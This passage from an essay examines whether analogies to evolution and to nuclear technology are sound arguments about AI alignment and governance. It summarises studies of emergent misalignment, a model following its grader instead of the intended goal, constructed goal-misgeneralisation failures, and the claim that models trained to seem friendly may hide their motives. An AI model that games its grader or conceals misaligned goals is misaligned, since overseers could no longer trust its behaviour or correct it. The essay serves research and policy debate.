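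Another failure has no obvious counterpart in evolution. Researchers found in 2025 that training a language model on insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and that the effect largely disappeared when they presented the code as material for a security course. One explanation, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes and extends, is that the model shifts towards malicious characters it learned from human writing. Natural selection had no such characters to start from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence that blocking a small set of activity patterns during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero, and that adding those patterns to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent.

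The argument also assumes that a misaligned AI will pursue its wrong goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates consistent errors from erratic ones by splitting error into bias squared plus variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. An erratic AI could cause accidents, but it would be much less likely to carry out a long plan against its makers.

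*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applies a different idea from evolution, treating alignment tests as selection acting on a population of models. In one simulation, harmful beliefs that scored well on the tests grew from 10 per cent of the initial pool to 32 per cent of the beliefs the models held at the end. Good beliefs scored equally well, so the tests removed mainly neutral ones. The result follows from the simulation's assumptions, but it is a clear warning about reusing the same tests.

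### Applying the historical tests

The six tests from the historical cases give the evolution analogy these scores:

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Part | Fitness matches the training score, but people disagree about whether the genome matches the weights or the training method |
| Number | No | It gives no rate of failure and no date |
| Correction | Part | People can check it on present models but not on much more capable ones |
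| Fiction | Part | Defenders admit differences but deny that they matter |
| Mathematics | Part | The equations show how traits change, not which goals a mind acquires |
| Method | Yes | Anyone can move the coin, whatever they think of evolution |

We can answer the questions about relations, numbers, fiction and method now. We will be able to answer the question about correction better as models improve, but the answer may come too late for the systems people most want to know about. That delay would matter because numbers and quick correction best separated the fruitful analogies from the sterile ones in the past. But people who reject the comparison with evolution still use the idea of goal misgeneralisation and the experiments on it, so the comparison looks fruitful even if it turns out to be false.

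Barnett and colleagues call the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book "unfalsifiable" because it predicts catastrophe from future systems but nothing testable about earlier ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its motives. Højmark's experiment suggests that this reply is partly right, because good behaviour under supervision doesn't show whether a model is aligned or just wants approval. But the experiment also shows that researchers can test for the difference, so defenders of the theory can make it testable.

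### Do the analogies pass for arguments?

In 2024 Matthew Barnett complained that people in AI safety use analogies as though they were arguments. An analogy, he wrote, can suggest that the speaker has a detailed model of future AI when they don't. People also pick the analogy that suits them, comparing AI to a chimpanzee that might attack its owner when they could equally well compare it to a golden retriever. Barnett accepts analogies as heuristics for explaining an idea. To use one as evidence, he thinks, a person should collect all the relevant precedents, including the inconvenient ones, and see how often the feared thing happened.

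Several readers replied that nobody can avoid analogies. Barnett's own forecast described AIs as "born directly into our society" and filling human-shaped roles, which makes them sound like children. One reader argued that such a hidden comparison is worse than an open one, because people may mistake it for a technical claim. Another doubted that Barnett's "straightforward extrapolation" from current trends was more than the same kind of informal reasoning. Others said analogies help two people quickly find where they disagree, and suggested pairing each analogy with a rival one. Barnett answered that he had labelled the forecast a picture, not an argument.

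The readers are right that analogies are hard to avoid, but this does not answer Barnett's main complaint, because a person can need an analogy to think about something and still have no evidence that it holds. Suggesting a rival analogy is useful because it exposes selective choice. Anyone who says "like evolution" should also have to explain why not "like dog breeding" or "like bringing up a child". The child comparison has its own problems, since scientists still dispute whether brains learn as neural networks do.

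### The nuclear analogy

Analogies also shape proposals for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. They cover the early control of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium.

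AI differs from nuclear technology in many known ways, which make up the negative analogy. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material. Once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it without the chips that trained it, which has no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

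Hatz argues that the comparison can be valuable even without a close likeness. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence. It provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also makes bold proposals thinkable, since governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a weapon.

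This is a good account of the analogy's heuristic role, and it explains why people still use the analogy despite a long list of differences. But if similarities provide models and differences provide lessons, no discovery about AI could count against the analogy. Hatz also selected works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations, so the review shows what users got from it, not how often it misled them. Some of those works warn that there was only one nuclear age to learn from.

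### When an analogy becomes a policy

Physicists could drop a false analogy whenever they liked, and it usually wasted little more than their time. A law, treaty or agency built on one is harder to drop because people invest in it, staff it and depend on it. If chips turn out not to be like uranium, an inspection system designed around chips could miss the main danger and still be difficult to replace.

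Nyrup's formula for the value of pursuing a hypothesis shows why this matters. Suppose an analogy has a 20 per cent chance of being right, acting on it is worth 10 if it is right, and the work costs 1. Refuting a hypothesis through research still teaches something, say a value of 1, but a mistaken policy does harm, say −5:

Research: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.8

Policy: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) − 1 = −3

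The same analogy can justify a research programme but not a law. The calculation changes again if the policy would prevent a great enough disaster. If it is worth 100 when the analogy is right, its expected value is 15. Yudkowsky and Soares think the stakes are this high, because an AI able to kill everyone would leave no chance to try again. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can find and correct mistakes. This disagreement affects policy at least as much as any dispute about evolution does, and we cannot settle it by studying evolution.

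### Why research it prompted is not evidence

An analogy can succeed in prompting research and still be wrong about what the researchers will find. Studying a feared outcome does not make it more likely, just as decades of searching for the planet Vulcan did not make it real.

How strongly a result supports an analogy depends on how the researchers got it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a failure. They trained a small language model to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label.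 The researchers describe such models as proofs that a failure can exist, and warn that natural failures may look different.

Højmark's result is stronger evidence, because nobody designed o3 to follow its grader. But it comes from a model without safety training, on tasks chosen to reveal the problem. Researchers who look for failures tend to report the ones they find, so a growing number of papers on misaligned goals partly reflects how many people are looking for them.

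### Questions to ask in advance

Six questions can help people judge an alignment analogy now:

1. **What is it meant to show?** One example can show that something is possible. It cannot show that it is likely, and still less which policy to adopt.
2. **What caused the outcome in the source, and does the target have that cause?** If people disagree about what corresponds to what, as they do about the genome, they should settle that before drawing conclusions.
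3. **What would a rival analogy suggest?** If evolution, dog breeding and childhood point in different directions, someone has to explain why one is closer.
4. **What could we observe in present systems that would count against it?** If its users can't name anything, it may be a useful picture but it isn't evidence.
5. **Does the conclusion stand without it?** Goal misgeneralisation does, because researchers have produced it in the laboratory.
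6. **What would it cost to act on it if it is false, or to ignore it if it is true?** Where both costs are high, steps that governments can reverse are safer than ones they cannot.

The evolution analogy does well on the fifth question if its users claim only that a trained system can acquire the wrong goal, but badly on the second and third if they claim that this is nearly certain. Answering the questions does not show whether failures in present models will grow, shrink or change their nature in much more capable ones, because only less capable models have been tested so far. Two people could also give the same answers to all six and still disagree about how large a risk justifies a policy that may prove mistaken.
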